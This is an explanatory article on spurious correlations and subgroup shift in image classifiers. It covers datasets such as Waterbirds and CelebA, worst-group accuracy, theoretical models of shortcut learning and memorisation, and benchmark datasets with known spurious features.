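# Using explanations to find subgroup shift and spurious correlations in image classifiers

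## What subgroup shift and spurious correlation are

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy" or "ill" for a chest X-ray. Engineers fit it to a training set of images whose classes they already know, then measure its accuracy, the share of images it gets right, on a separate test set. They usually fit the classifier by minimising the average loss over the training set, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or standard training.

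An image classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small set of images. Often the cause is a spurious correlation, in which a feature such as the background is associated with the class in the training set but has no lasting connection with it. A classifier that uses the background will do well on most images and badly on the few where the usual association doesn't hold. If those images become more common in use than they were in training, overall accuracy falls too. This change in the proportions of different kinds of images is a subgroup shift, which many papers call a subpopulation shift. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone.

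### The Waterbirds dataset

Research on both problems relies heavily on an artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 and pasting them onto scenes from another collection, Places. To cut out the birds, they used masks included in the first collection that mark which pixels belong to the bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show an ocean or a lake, and the land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

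The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background predicts the bird's type well there, even though it doesn't determine it. Recent papers still use the dataset, including *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

Two classes and two backgrounds make four subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total, with only 56 in the smallest subgroup, waterbirds on land. The full breakdown below comes from the supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on using heatmaps to find subgroups. Engineers use the validation set to choose settings such as the length of training.

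| Subgroup | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) list these four counts with the two bird classes swapped. The original paper's count of 56 waterbirds on land shows that this is an error. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives the correct training counts and adds that some of the dataset's labels are wrong.

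In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, half the birds in each class are on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues chose this even split because a 95/5 split would have left too few images to measure accuracy on the rare subgroups.

### Subgroups, core features and spurious features

An attribute is any property of an image other than its class, such as the background in Waterbirds, the scanner used in a hospital, or the sex of the person in a portrait. It may or may not have been recorded. A subgroup is all the images that share a class and an attribute value, such as waterbirds on land, and a subgroup label records which subgroup an image belongs to. Minority subgroups are rare in the training data, usually because their attribute value is associated with a different class. In Waterbirds, the minority subgroups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which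 together make up 240 images, or 5.0% of the training set.

Core features belong to what the label means, such as the shape of a bird's bill or feet. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) has a formal version of "stable". Split the image into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$, and let $y$ be the label. Then

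$$P_{train}(x^c \mid y) = P_{test}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{train}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{test}(x^s \mid y).$$

In Waterbirds, landbirds look the same in the training and test sets, but the chance that a landbird appears on water rises from 5% to 50%. Oddly, this definition requires two datasets. If the test set had kept the 95/5 placement, the background would not count as spurious, even though a classifier might use it just as much.

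Researchers use the term "spurious correlation" more loosely than the formula does. The survey *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes four meanings. A correlation may count as spurious because it does not carry over to unseen data (44% of the papers), because it is irrelevant to the task (36%), because using it does harm (28%), or because a person would not use it (18%). Some papers mix several of these meanings, and a correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. A person, too, will guess that a blurred bird on a lake is a duck, and in the wild that is a sensible guess. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a dataset of dog breeds against varying backgrounds, allows for such use of context but describes it as harmful when the context alone triggers a class although the object is not in the picture. So whether a background is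 spurious depends partly on where people will use the classifier.

Spurious correlations mostly come from the way data is collected. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists selection bias, over-representation of some groups and sampling noise as sources. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. The paper also lists other names for the problem, including shortcut learning and group robustness.

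In Waterbirds, a classifier can reach high training accuracy using only the background. A rule that labels every water scene "waterbird" and every land scene "landbird" is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%). It is right on only half of the test images (2,897 of 5,794), and it misclassifies every image in both minority subgroups.

A training score of 95% doesn't reveal that last result, so papers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any subgroup. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to a ResNet-50, a common image network, and got 97.3% average accuracy on the Waterbirds test images but 60.0% in the worst subgroup. To compute the average, they weighted each subgroup's test accuracy by its share of the *training* set, so the 97.3% describes performance on images with the same mix of subgroups as in training.

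In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that large models had the highest error on waterbirds on land. A 40% error rate on this subgroup would lower average accuracy by about half a percentage point if each subgroup were weighted by its share of the training set. If every test image counted equally, it would lower the average by 4.4 points, to at most 95.6%.

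Average accuracy can also hide the effect of a repair. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), several ways of balancing the classes gave nearly identical average accuracy on Waterbirds and differed mainly in their accuracy on the minority subgroups. Worst-group accuracy is noisier, however. In one comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, the standard deviation for standard training was 0.2 points for the Waterbirds average and 1.9 points for the worst subgroup. The validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land, so engineers who choose settings by worst-group accuracy there rely on even less data.

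### Data as a mixture of subgroups

Write $P_g$ for the distribution of images in subgroup $g$, $\alpha_g$ for that subgroup's share of the training data and $\beta_g$ for its share of the data in use. Both sets of shares sum to one. In the notation of Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*,

$$P_{train} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{test} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g.$$

Subgroup shift occurs when the weights differ but each $P_g$ stays the same. Overall accuracy is also a weighted average, the sum over all subgroups of each subgroup's share times its accuracy.

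A hypothetical classifier is 98% accurate on the majority and 60% accurate on a minority. At a 95/5 mix, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1%. At a 50/50 mix, it falls to 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 = 79%, even though the model and its accuracy on each subgroup have not changed. The mixes are those of Waterbirds, where the minority subgroups make up 5.0% of the training set and 50.0% of the test set.

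With two subgroups, the drop equals the change in the minority's share times the accuracy gap, or 0.45 × 38 = 17.1 points. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) contains the general result for any number of subgroups. The paper is about models for tabular data, but the algebra is the same for images. The effect of a shift depends on how far the proportions move, how much the error differs between subgroups, and whether the harder or the easier subgroups become more common. If the minority's share fell from 5% to 1%, the same classifier would score 97.6% and appear to have improved.

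Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the subgroup accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, however the subgroup proportions change. Sagawa and colleagues build their training method on this fact. The guarantee covers only mixtures of the defined subgroups, and it fails if the images within a subgroup change. For example, a new camera that blurs every photograph changes the $P_g$ themselves, and so changes the accuracy within each subgroup. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) treats the two kinds of change separately, on the grounds that practitioners often want an alarm for changes inside subgroups but not for changes in their proportions. However, someone whose classifier has a weak minority subgroup needs an alarm for the proportions too.

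*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a shift can arise in medicine. A manufacturer validates a classifier for eye disease on images from many sites and devices, but most of the hospitals that then use it have poorer imaging. Each of their images resembles something in the validation data, so a check for unusual single images finds nothing, even though the collection as a whole is different. The hospitals could count patient attributes and scanner settings instead, but often nobody has measured, or even identified, the attribute that matters.

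### Four basic shifts

Training data can be lopsided in several ways, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sort into four basic shifts. They treat an image $x$ as a set of core features $x_{core}$ together with attributes $a$, and rewrite the probability of class $y$ with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y).$$

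The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which Yang and colleagues assume is stable. The second, the attribute factor, is 1 when the attribute adds no information about the class beyond what the core features provide. The third, the class factor, is how common the class is. A skewed training set distorts the attribute factor or the class factor, which distorts the classifier's predictions.

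In a *spurious correlation*, an attribute occurs with one class far more often than it does overall in the training data, but not in the test data. The attribute factor is then well above 1 for that class, and the classifier is more likely to predict that class whenever the attribute appears. MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, is a simple example because the cats are more often indoors and the dogs more often outdoors.

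*Attribute imbalance* is a shortage of some attribute value within a class. The classifier sees few training examples with that value and predicts less confidently on such images, even if the value doesn't point to the wrong class. For MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, Yang and colleagues use race and gender together as the attribute. The largest subgroup has 68,575 training images and the smallest has 7,846.

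In *class imbalance*, one class has far fewer training examples than another. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs, usually used to train classifiers to distinguish blond hair from any other colour. Idrissi and colleagues found that 14.9% of its training images show blond hair, so a classifier tends to predict "not blond" when an image is ambiguous.

*Attribute generalisation* is the extreme case, in which an attribute value is absent from training and appears only in use, so that $\alpha_g = 0$ but $\beta_g > 0$. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes a near case, in which a classifier for dogs and cats is trained mostly on Labradors and beagles and then used mostly on Chihuahuas and pit bulls. The example would fit exactly if the training set contained no Chihuahuas. Living17, an image dataset with 17 classes, tests classifiers on unseen subclasses.

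Real datasets usually combine several of these shifts. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds as having three, all but attribute generalisation: landbirds mostly appear on land (spurious correlation), land backgrounds outnumber water backgrounds by 3,554 to 1,241 (attribute imbalance), and landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,682 to 1,113 (class imbalance). The type of shift matters for repair because the retraining methods they tested helped consistently only against spurious correlation and class imbalance.

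The word "shift" in this scheme can mislead. The definitions compare the training set with a test set without the skew, but real test sets are not always free of it. In the Waterbirds test set, 78% of the birds are still landbirds. Rudner and colleagues write that blond hair is more common in CelebA's test set than in its training set, but the published counts give 13.3% in the test set and 14.9% in the training set. For CelebA, the "shift" is mostly the difference from a hypothetical balanced dataset, and nobody has observed a change of that size between the training and test sets.

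### Three questions to keep apart

When a classifier makes unexpected errors, its user may want to know whether the mix of the data has changed, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and which subgroup the errors affect. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two, though they are easy to confuse.

In CelebA, a classifier can do poorly on one subgroup even when subgroup proportions are similar in the training and test sets. Blond men make up 0.9% of the images in both sets, and the other subgroups' proportions differ by at most five percentage points. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst subgroup. Comparing subgroup proportions between the two sets would give little warning of this problem.

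A large subgroup shift can leave overall accuracy unchanged. If a classifier has 94% accuracy in every subgroup and the minority's share rises from 5% to 50%, overall accuracy is still 94%. A detector would be correct to report this shift, but an engineer might reasonably do nothing about it.

A classifier can also perform poorly on a subgroup without relying on any spurious feature. Koch and colleagues made a version of a handwritten-digit dataset in which a corruption covers much of the digit in some images. As long as the corruption affects all ten digits equally, it makes them harder to read but doesn't help predict the label. Accuracy will fall if such images become more common, but a method for removing spurious features would have nothing to remove. If one subgroup has more wrong labels than the others, the classifier's score there also drops, because some of its correct answers are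 counted as errors.

A model can rely on a spurious feature without this showing in its accuracy figures. A classifier that used only the background would score 100% on a Waterbirds test set without minority images. Detecting reliance requires altering the images or looking inside the model. *ExMap* removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images, and the mean accuracy of a model with standard training fell from 98.1% to 44.2%. The birds and their class proportions were unchanged, so the model must have depended on the backgrounds. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Always answering "landbird" would score more than 75%, so the empty backgrounds probably also misled the model, because it had seen no such images in training.

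Explanation methods mostly address this question of reliance. Feature attribution scores how much each pixel or region contributed to a prediction. The scores are usually drawn as a heatmap, and one that is bright over the lake and dim over the duck would suggest that the classifier relies on the background. Concept methods link a property that people can name, such as water or stripes, to a direction or unit inside the network and measure how much predictions depend on it. A counterfactual image changes one aspect of the original, such as putting the same duck on a forest floor, to test whether the prediction changes. Other methods rank training images by how strongly they pushed the classifier towards a given prediction. If a woodpecker on a lake is classified as "waterbird", the top-ranked images might be mostly gulls at sea.

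## Why classifiers fail on minority subgroups

The simplest reason standard training fails on a minority subgroup is that using a spurious feature lowers the average loss. Networks also tend to pick up that feature early in training, and large ones can then memorise the few images that contradict it. A subgroup can also be hard to classify for reasons that don't involve a spurious feature.

### Average loss rewards the spurious feature

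A model with only two features is enough to show the first cause. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use one that translates easily into birds and backgrounds. Let $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $a$ be +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier receives one number for the background, $z_s$, and one for the bird, $z_c$, each with noise of standard deviation 1:

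$$z_s \sim N(2a, 1), \qquad z_c \sim N(y, 1).$$

The background signal is twice as strong as the bird signal. The classifier computes $w_s z_s + w_c z_c$ and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. In the majority the background matches the bird ($a = y$), and in the minority it doesn't ($a = -y$), so the accuracies are

$$\text{Acc}_{maj} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2w_s + w_c}{\sqrt{w_s^2 + w_c^2}}\right), \qquad \text{Acc}_{min} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2w_s + w_c}{\sqrt{w_s^2 + w_c^2}}\right),$$

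where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

The weights (2, 1) are the best for majority images alone. Their accuracy is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{5})$ = 98.7% on the majority and $\Phi(-3/\sqrt{5})$ = 9.0% on the minority. The weights (0, 1) exclude the background and give an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$ = 84.1% on both.

| Weights | Majority | Minority | Average at 95/5 | Average at 50/50 |
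|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 98.7% | 9.0% | 94.2% | 53.9% |
| (0.9, 1) | 98.1% | 27.6% | 94.6% | 62.9% |
| (0, 1) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

At a 95/5 mix, ignoring the background would raise accuracy on the minority by 75 points but lower average accuracy by ten. A training procedure that optimizes only average accuracy will therefore keep using the background. The weights (0.9, 1) come close to the best average accuracy any linear rule can reach at this mix, but they still misclassify nearly three quarters of the minority. Collecting more images in the same proportions would not help, because the rule is already nearly optimal for those proportions. The bird-only rule would beat the weights (2, 1) on average only if the minority's share exceeded about 16%.

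Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of weights gives more than 84.1% accuracy on the worse of the two subgroups, and that only a zero weight on the background reaches that figure. A separate classifier for the minority, with weights (−2, 1), would get 98.7% of that subgroup right by treating land as evidence of a waterbird. Garg and colleagues use this gap of 14.6 points to argue for splitting a network into specialised branches. The full gain is out of reach in practice, because choosing the right branch requires knowing whether the background matches the bird. Knowing that and the background is enough to determine the bird's class without a classifier.

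For real networks, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula of the same shape. It applies to the embedding, the list of numbers that a network's last layer receives. When the minority is the worst subgroup, its error is

$$E = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, r_s D_s - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_c D_c\right).$$

Here $D_s$ is the distance between the average embeddings of one class on different backgrounds, and $D_c$ is the distance between the average embeddings of different classes on the same background. $r_s$ and $r_c$ measure how closely the last layer's weights line up with the directions of those two differences. With the weights (2, 1), the two-feature model has $D_s = 4$, $D_c = 2$, $r_s = 0.894$ and $r_c = 0.447$, and the formula gives an error of 91.0%, which matches the 9.0% accuracy above. A background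 can therefore cause errors either by moving the embeddings far apart or by getting a large weight in the last layer.

### Networks often learn the spurious feature first

The calculation so far concerns only which final weights are best. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, study how a network gets there. They analyse a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step that reduces the loss. Each image is the sum of a core vector $v_c$, a spurious vector $v_s$ and noise. In the first steps the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the contribution of each feature to its output grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$:

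$$\text{core} \propto t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{spurious} \propto t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

Of the $n$ training images, $n_c$ belong to class $c$. The spurious feature appears in $n_{c,s}$ images of that class and in $n_{c',s}$ images of the other class. So the spurious feature grows faster than the core feature when

$$(n_{c,s} - n_{c',s})\,\|v_s\|^2 > n_c\,\|v_c\|^2.$$

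The exceptions in Waterbirds do little to slow this growth. The dataset has 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water, a difference of 873, compared with 1,113 waterbirds in all. The water background would therefore outpace the waterbird if the background's vector were more than 13% longer than the waterbird's. For land backgrounds and landbirds, the threshold would be 3%. These percentages are only illustrative, because photographs don't come with measured vector lengths.

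A second theorem covers the moment when the nearly linear phase ends. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as $R = \sigma / \|v\|$, the spread of the feature divided by its magnitude. Let $R_s$ and $R_c$ be the ratios for the spurious and core features. If the classes are balanced and the minority subgroups are small enough, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on a majority image, where the target output is +1 or −1. If the background's ratio is a tenth of the bird's, the bird contributes at most about 0.14. In the two-feature model, $R_s/R_c$ is one half and the limit is about 0.71, so the bird can still contribute much of the output. The theorem therefore predicts near-total reliance on the spurious feature only when its noise-to-signal ratio is much lower than the core feature's.

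Once a classifier can label the majority subgroup correctly from the background alone, its loss on those images is close to zero, and they have little further effect on the weights. The classifier can then keep relying on the background for the rest of training.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues checked this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the class. In their version, each of five classes had its own colour in 99.5% of training images. A small network's output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second pass through the data. With standard training, test accuracy averaged 20.1%, about the same as guessing, and was 0.0% in the worst subgroup. They found a less artificial case in Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. By the eighth pass, a ResNet-50 had linked green leaves with insects, and heatmaps showed the same link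 at the end of training. The network mistook many frogs for insects. Its accuracy was 96.0% overall and 80.8% on the minority subgroup of frogs.

These proofs rest on strong simplifications. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) points out that the 2024 analysis uses a squared loss and replaces the network with a near-linear approximation. It proves a similar ordering for nonlinear networks in a problem built on XOR, where two inputs determine the label only together. The paper also says that repair methods commonly assume networks learn spurious features faster, and it calls this assumption tenuous. The theorems show when this happens, but an engineer can't assume it will happen on a new dataset.

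*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has a condition that is easier to remember. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training images in which the attribute matches the label, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the two features. The spurious feature dominates when

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

A spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature dominates once it matches the label in more than 75% of images. In tests with a linear model on synthetic data, the highest loss among minority examples changed as the condition predicts. With classes of equal size, the 2024 inequality contains the same factor, $2\alpha - 1$, but applies it to squared magnitudes. Both conditions depend on how strong the feature is and how skewed the data is, so a very prominent background can cause problems even in a moderately skewed dataset.

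### Large networks can memorise the exceptions

A classifier that relies on the background makes errors on the minority images in its training set. Further training can remove those errors without the classifier learning to recognise birds any better, because a large network can memorise an image by fitting details that don't help with other images, such as an odd twig in one corner. Researchers call a model overparameterised when it is much larger than it needs to be to fit every training image.

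Sagawa and colleagues studied the effect of model size in 2020. For CelebA, they trained a ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18, turned the output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and fitted a linear classifier to them. They also built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points. In the main experiments, they multiplied each example's loss by the inverse of its subgroup's share of the training data, so every subgroup counted equally. The table gives the test error in the worst subgroup.

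| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted loss | Large models, reweighted loss | Standard training, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error, even though they made no training errors in any subgroup.

The synthetic data help explain why. Each point has 100 core coordinates and 100 spurious ones, and 90% of the points belong to the majority. The average of the core coordinates has mean 1 and unit noise, like the bird in the two-feature model, so a rule based on it would misclassify about 15.9% of points. The average of the spurious coordinates is almost free of noise. To reach zero training error, a model using the core feature would have to memorise roughly 476 of the 3,000 points, whereas one using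 the spurious feature would have to memorise only the 300 minority points. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* proves this for linear models. When many weight vectors fit all the data, gradient descent approaches the one with the smallest norm, and each memorised point adds to the norm. The squared norm grows at most in proportion to the number of minority points if the model uses the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole training set if it uses only the core feature. Gradient descent therefore favours the spurious feature when the minority is small enough. Reweighting makes no difference in this setting, because the smallest-norm solution that fits every point is the same whatever the points' weights. The theorem requires a majority share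 of at least 99.95%, far more extreme than in Waterbirds, so it supports the mechanism but does not predict the measured errors.

In the simulations, increasing model size hurt performance on the worst subgroup only when both the majority fraction and the relative clarity of the spurious feature were high enough. When the subgroups were equal in size, the large models did better on the worst subgroup than all the small ones. Making the spurious feature clearer hurt large models but had no significant effect on small ones.

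Standard training did badly at every model size, as the last column of the table shows, so the summary later writers sometimes give, "large models are worse for minorities", is too broad. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested standard training across several families of image and text networks and found that larger models did no worse on the worst subgroup. Larger pre-trained networks did better on Waterbirds, where moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 cut worst-group error by about 18%. Networks trained from scratch showed no such gain, so the extra size may help only with pre-training. An engineer without subgroup labels can't reweight by subgroup, and on this evidence has little reason to choose a small network.

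### Which parts of the network memorise

Two papers from 2025 looked for memorised minority images inside trained networks. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. They treated each channel, a filter that produces one map of the image, as a neuron. They picked the one to three neurons with the largest weights, or with the largest gradients for a given subgroup, and set them to zero, gave them new random values or added noise to them.

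Zeroing these few neurons changed training accuracy by up to 12.0 points in the minority subgroups and by at most 2.2 points in the majority. Replacing their weights with new random values had effects of similar size, and adding a little noise had smaller effects. On CelebA, training accuracy changed by about 9 to 11 points for blond men and by at most 5.4 points for any other subgroup. Test accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changed. When You and colleagues zeroed the three neurons with the largest weights, accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 10.7 points in the training set and 0.3 points in the test set. We would expect a larger change in training accuracy if the neurons store particular training images, but 10.7 points is only six of the 56 training images. For landbirds on water, zeroing the same neurons changed training accuracy by 1.6 points and test accuracy by 2.2, which doesn't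 fit this pattern.

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) removed neurons one at a time from a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA until its prediction for a given image flipped. They chose neurons whose removal would disturb other predictions as little as possible. They did this for 100 images of blond men and 100 from the other subgroups, and the blond men's predictions flipped after fewer removals. They take this as a sign of memorisation, though an image close to the boundary between classes would also flip easily. For each blond man, they then tested the model without the neurons whose removal had flipped his prediction, and worst-group accuracy on the test set rose in about 75% of cases.

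They also trained a network with a few neurons assigned to each training image, in addition to a set that all images shared. Worst-group test accuracy levelled off at around 45% with the assigned neurons in place, compared with around 80% without them. This is stronger evidence of harm than the pruning results, because the experimenters decided in advance where memorising could happen. But the two papers disagree on what the neurons do. Removing them barely affected test images in You and colleagues' network, but usually helped in Nanfack and Belilovsky's. The papers used different datasets and chose neurons in different ways, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

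### Where the accounts agree and differ

In all the accounts, the failure requires an imbalanced dataset and a spurious feature that is stronger or less noisy than the core feature. The accounts differ on whether the classifier must also memorise training examples. In the two-feature model, it doesn't have to. The bird signal is noisy, so the background adds information about the label, and the best rule for the training mix uses it even with unlimited data. If the core feature determined the label perfectly, a classifier could ignore the background without losing accuracy.

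*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) analyses that second situation. In its simulation, the core feature always matches the label, while the spurious feature matches it in only 90% of training examples but has a scale five times larger. A linear model learns the spurious feature first. If the examples contain no individual noise, errors on the minority then push the model towards the core feature until it classifies both subgroups correctly. If each example has its own noise, the model uses that noise to memorise the minority examples, and the training loss falls to zero without pushing the model further towards the core feature. In this account, learning the spurious feature early is harmful only because memorisation prevents the model from correcting it later.

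Which account fits a real network depends partly on how well it does on the minority images it trained on. Low training accuracy there means that the network never fitted them, and high training accuracy with low test accuracy points to memorising. The large models of Sagawa and colleagues clearly belong to the second case. The Waterbirds network of You and colleagues is mostly the first:

| Subgroup | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
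|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The network's accuracy on landbirds is 61 points lower on water than on land in the test set, and the gap is already 50 points in the training set. Memorising can't be the main cause, because the network gets many of these images wrong even in training. However, You et al. kept the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, which may have ended training before it could memorise more.

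Nanfack and Belilovsky cite earlier work showing that memorising training examples can improve accuracy on new data. For example, if a bird species appears in only one training photograph, a classifier may have to memorise that photograph to recognise the species in new ones.

### Too few examples of a hard subgroup

A classifier can also fail on a subgroup because it was trained on too few examples of something difficult, such as the partly covered digits described earlier. This cause is easy to confuse with reliance on a spurious feature, since minority subgroups are small by definition.

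To separate the effect of the spurious feature from that of subgroup size, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature in their synthetic data with noise and kept the minority at 10% of the points. Large models now did best on the worst subgroup, so the minority's small size did not by itself make them fail. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reports a compatible result for a regression model with two groups, where a larger model generally improves minority performance or leaves it stable.

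Another of their experiments applies the same logic to real photographs. They discarded images at random until all four subgroups were as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with over 60% for large networks trained on everything with the reweighted loss. The number of blond men was the same in both cases, so there were enough of them to learn from, and the trouble lay in their proportion to the rest. (The use of balanced data as a repair belongs with the other retraining methods.)

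Subgroup size is also a poor guide to which subgroup a classifier will do worst on. The network in You et al. did worse on landbirds on water than on waterbirds on land, although the training set contains more than three times as many landbirds on water.

Outside such experiments, the two causes can occur together. Pham and colleagues mention classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These classifiers did poorly on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. If untreated cases also tend to be milder and harder to see, removing the reliance on drains would only partly help, and the classifier would still need more X-rays of untreated patients.

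## Test datasets with known spurious features

With real data such as chest X-rays, nobody knows how much of a classifier's error comes from a spurious feature, so researchers test diagnostic methods on datasets where they know the spurious feature. UrbanCars and Waterbirds are best for testing heatmaps, because researchers pasted the images together and know which part each pixel came from. CelebA is better for methods that name a feature without locating it. MetaShift and BREEDS suit tests for a change in the mix of subgroups. ImageNet-W is useful because its spurious feature arose by accident in a widely used dataset.

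| Dataset | Classes | Spurious attribute | Strength in the training data | Can it be located? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird, landbird | Water or land background | 95% | Yes, everything outside the bird |
| CelebA | Blond, not blond | Sex | 94% of blond people are women | No |
| MetaShift | 410 everyday classes, such as cat | Context, such as "indoors" or "with a sink" | The user decides | Objects yes, general settings no |
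| BREEDS | 13 to 30 broad classes | None inserted | Does not apply | No |
| Spawrious | Four dog breeds | Six backgrounds | 87–97%, or 100% in one version | Yes, after outlining the dog |
| UrbanCars | Urban car, country car | Background and a second object | 95% for each | Yes, both |
| ImageNet-W | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Watermark | Unknown | Yes, the centre of the image |

### Real photographs sorted by attribute

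The CelebA training set contains 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, according to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Women make up 94.3% of the blond people, close to the 95% in Waterbirds, but the non-blond people divide almost evenly between the sexes. A classifier that used only a person's sex could do no better than answer "not blond" every time, which is right for 85.1% of the images, whereas the background alone gives 95% in Waterbirds. A diagnostic method should therefore find that a CelebA classifier relies partly on sex and partly on hair. There is also no correct region to compare a heatmap with, since a beard, short hair or the shape of a jaw could all reveal a person's sex.

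*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) offers many more attributes. Liang and Zou built it from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with tags for the objects in each one. They grouped the images in each class that share a second tag into sets such as "cat with sink", which gave 12,868 sets across 410 classes, with about 200 images per set. They also computed a distance between sets from the number of images they share. To simulate a subgroup shift, a user draws the training and test images from the same sets in different proportions.

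A user can also train and test on different sets. Liang and Zou trained classifiers on images of cats on sofas and beds and of dogs in various settings, then tested them on 129 images of dogs on shelves. As the distance between the training and test dog images grew from 0.44 to 1.43, the accuracy of standard training fell from 84.4% to 24.0%, and the classifier at the largest distance labeled most of the dogs as cats. A photograph of a dog with a frisbee on grass belongs to two sets, so users have to remove such duplicates from the training data. The tags also don't cover every difference between sets. For example, indoor and outdoor photographs also differ in lighting, so a method that identifies lighting as the spurious feature may be right.

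*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) merges classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into broader ones. It splits the original classes at random between training and testing, so the classifier is tested only on kinds it has never seen (attribute generalisation). It inserts no spurious feature. The four tasks include Living-17, and each broad class contains between 4 and 20 of the original classes.

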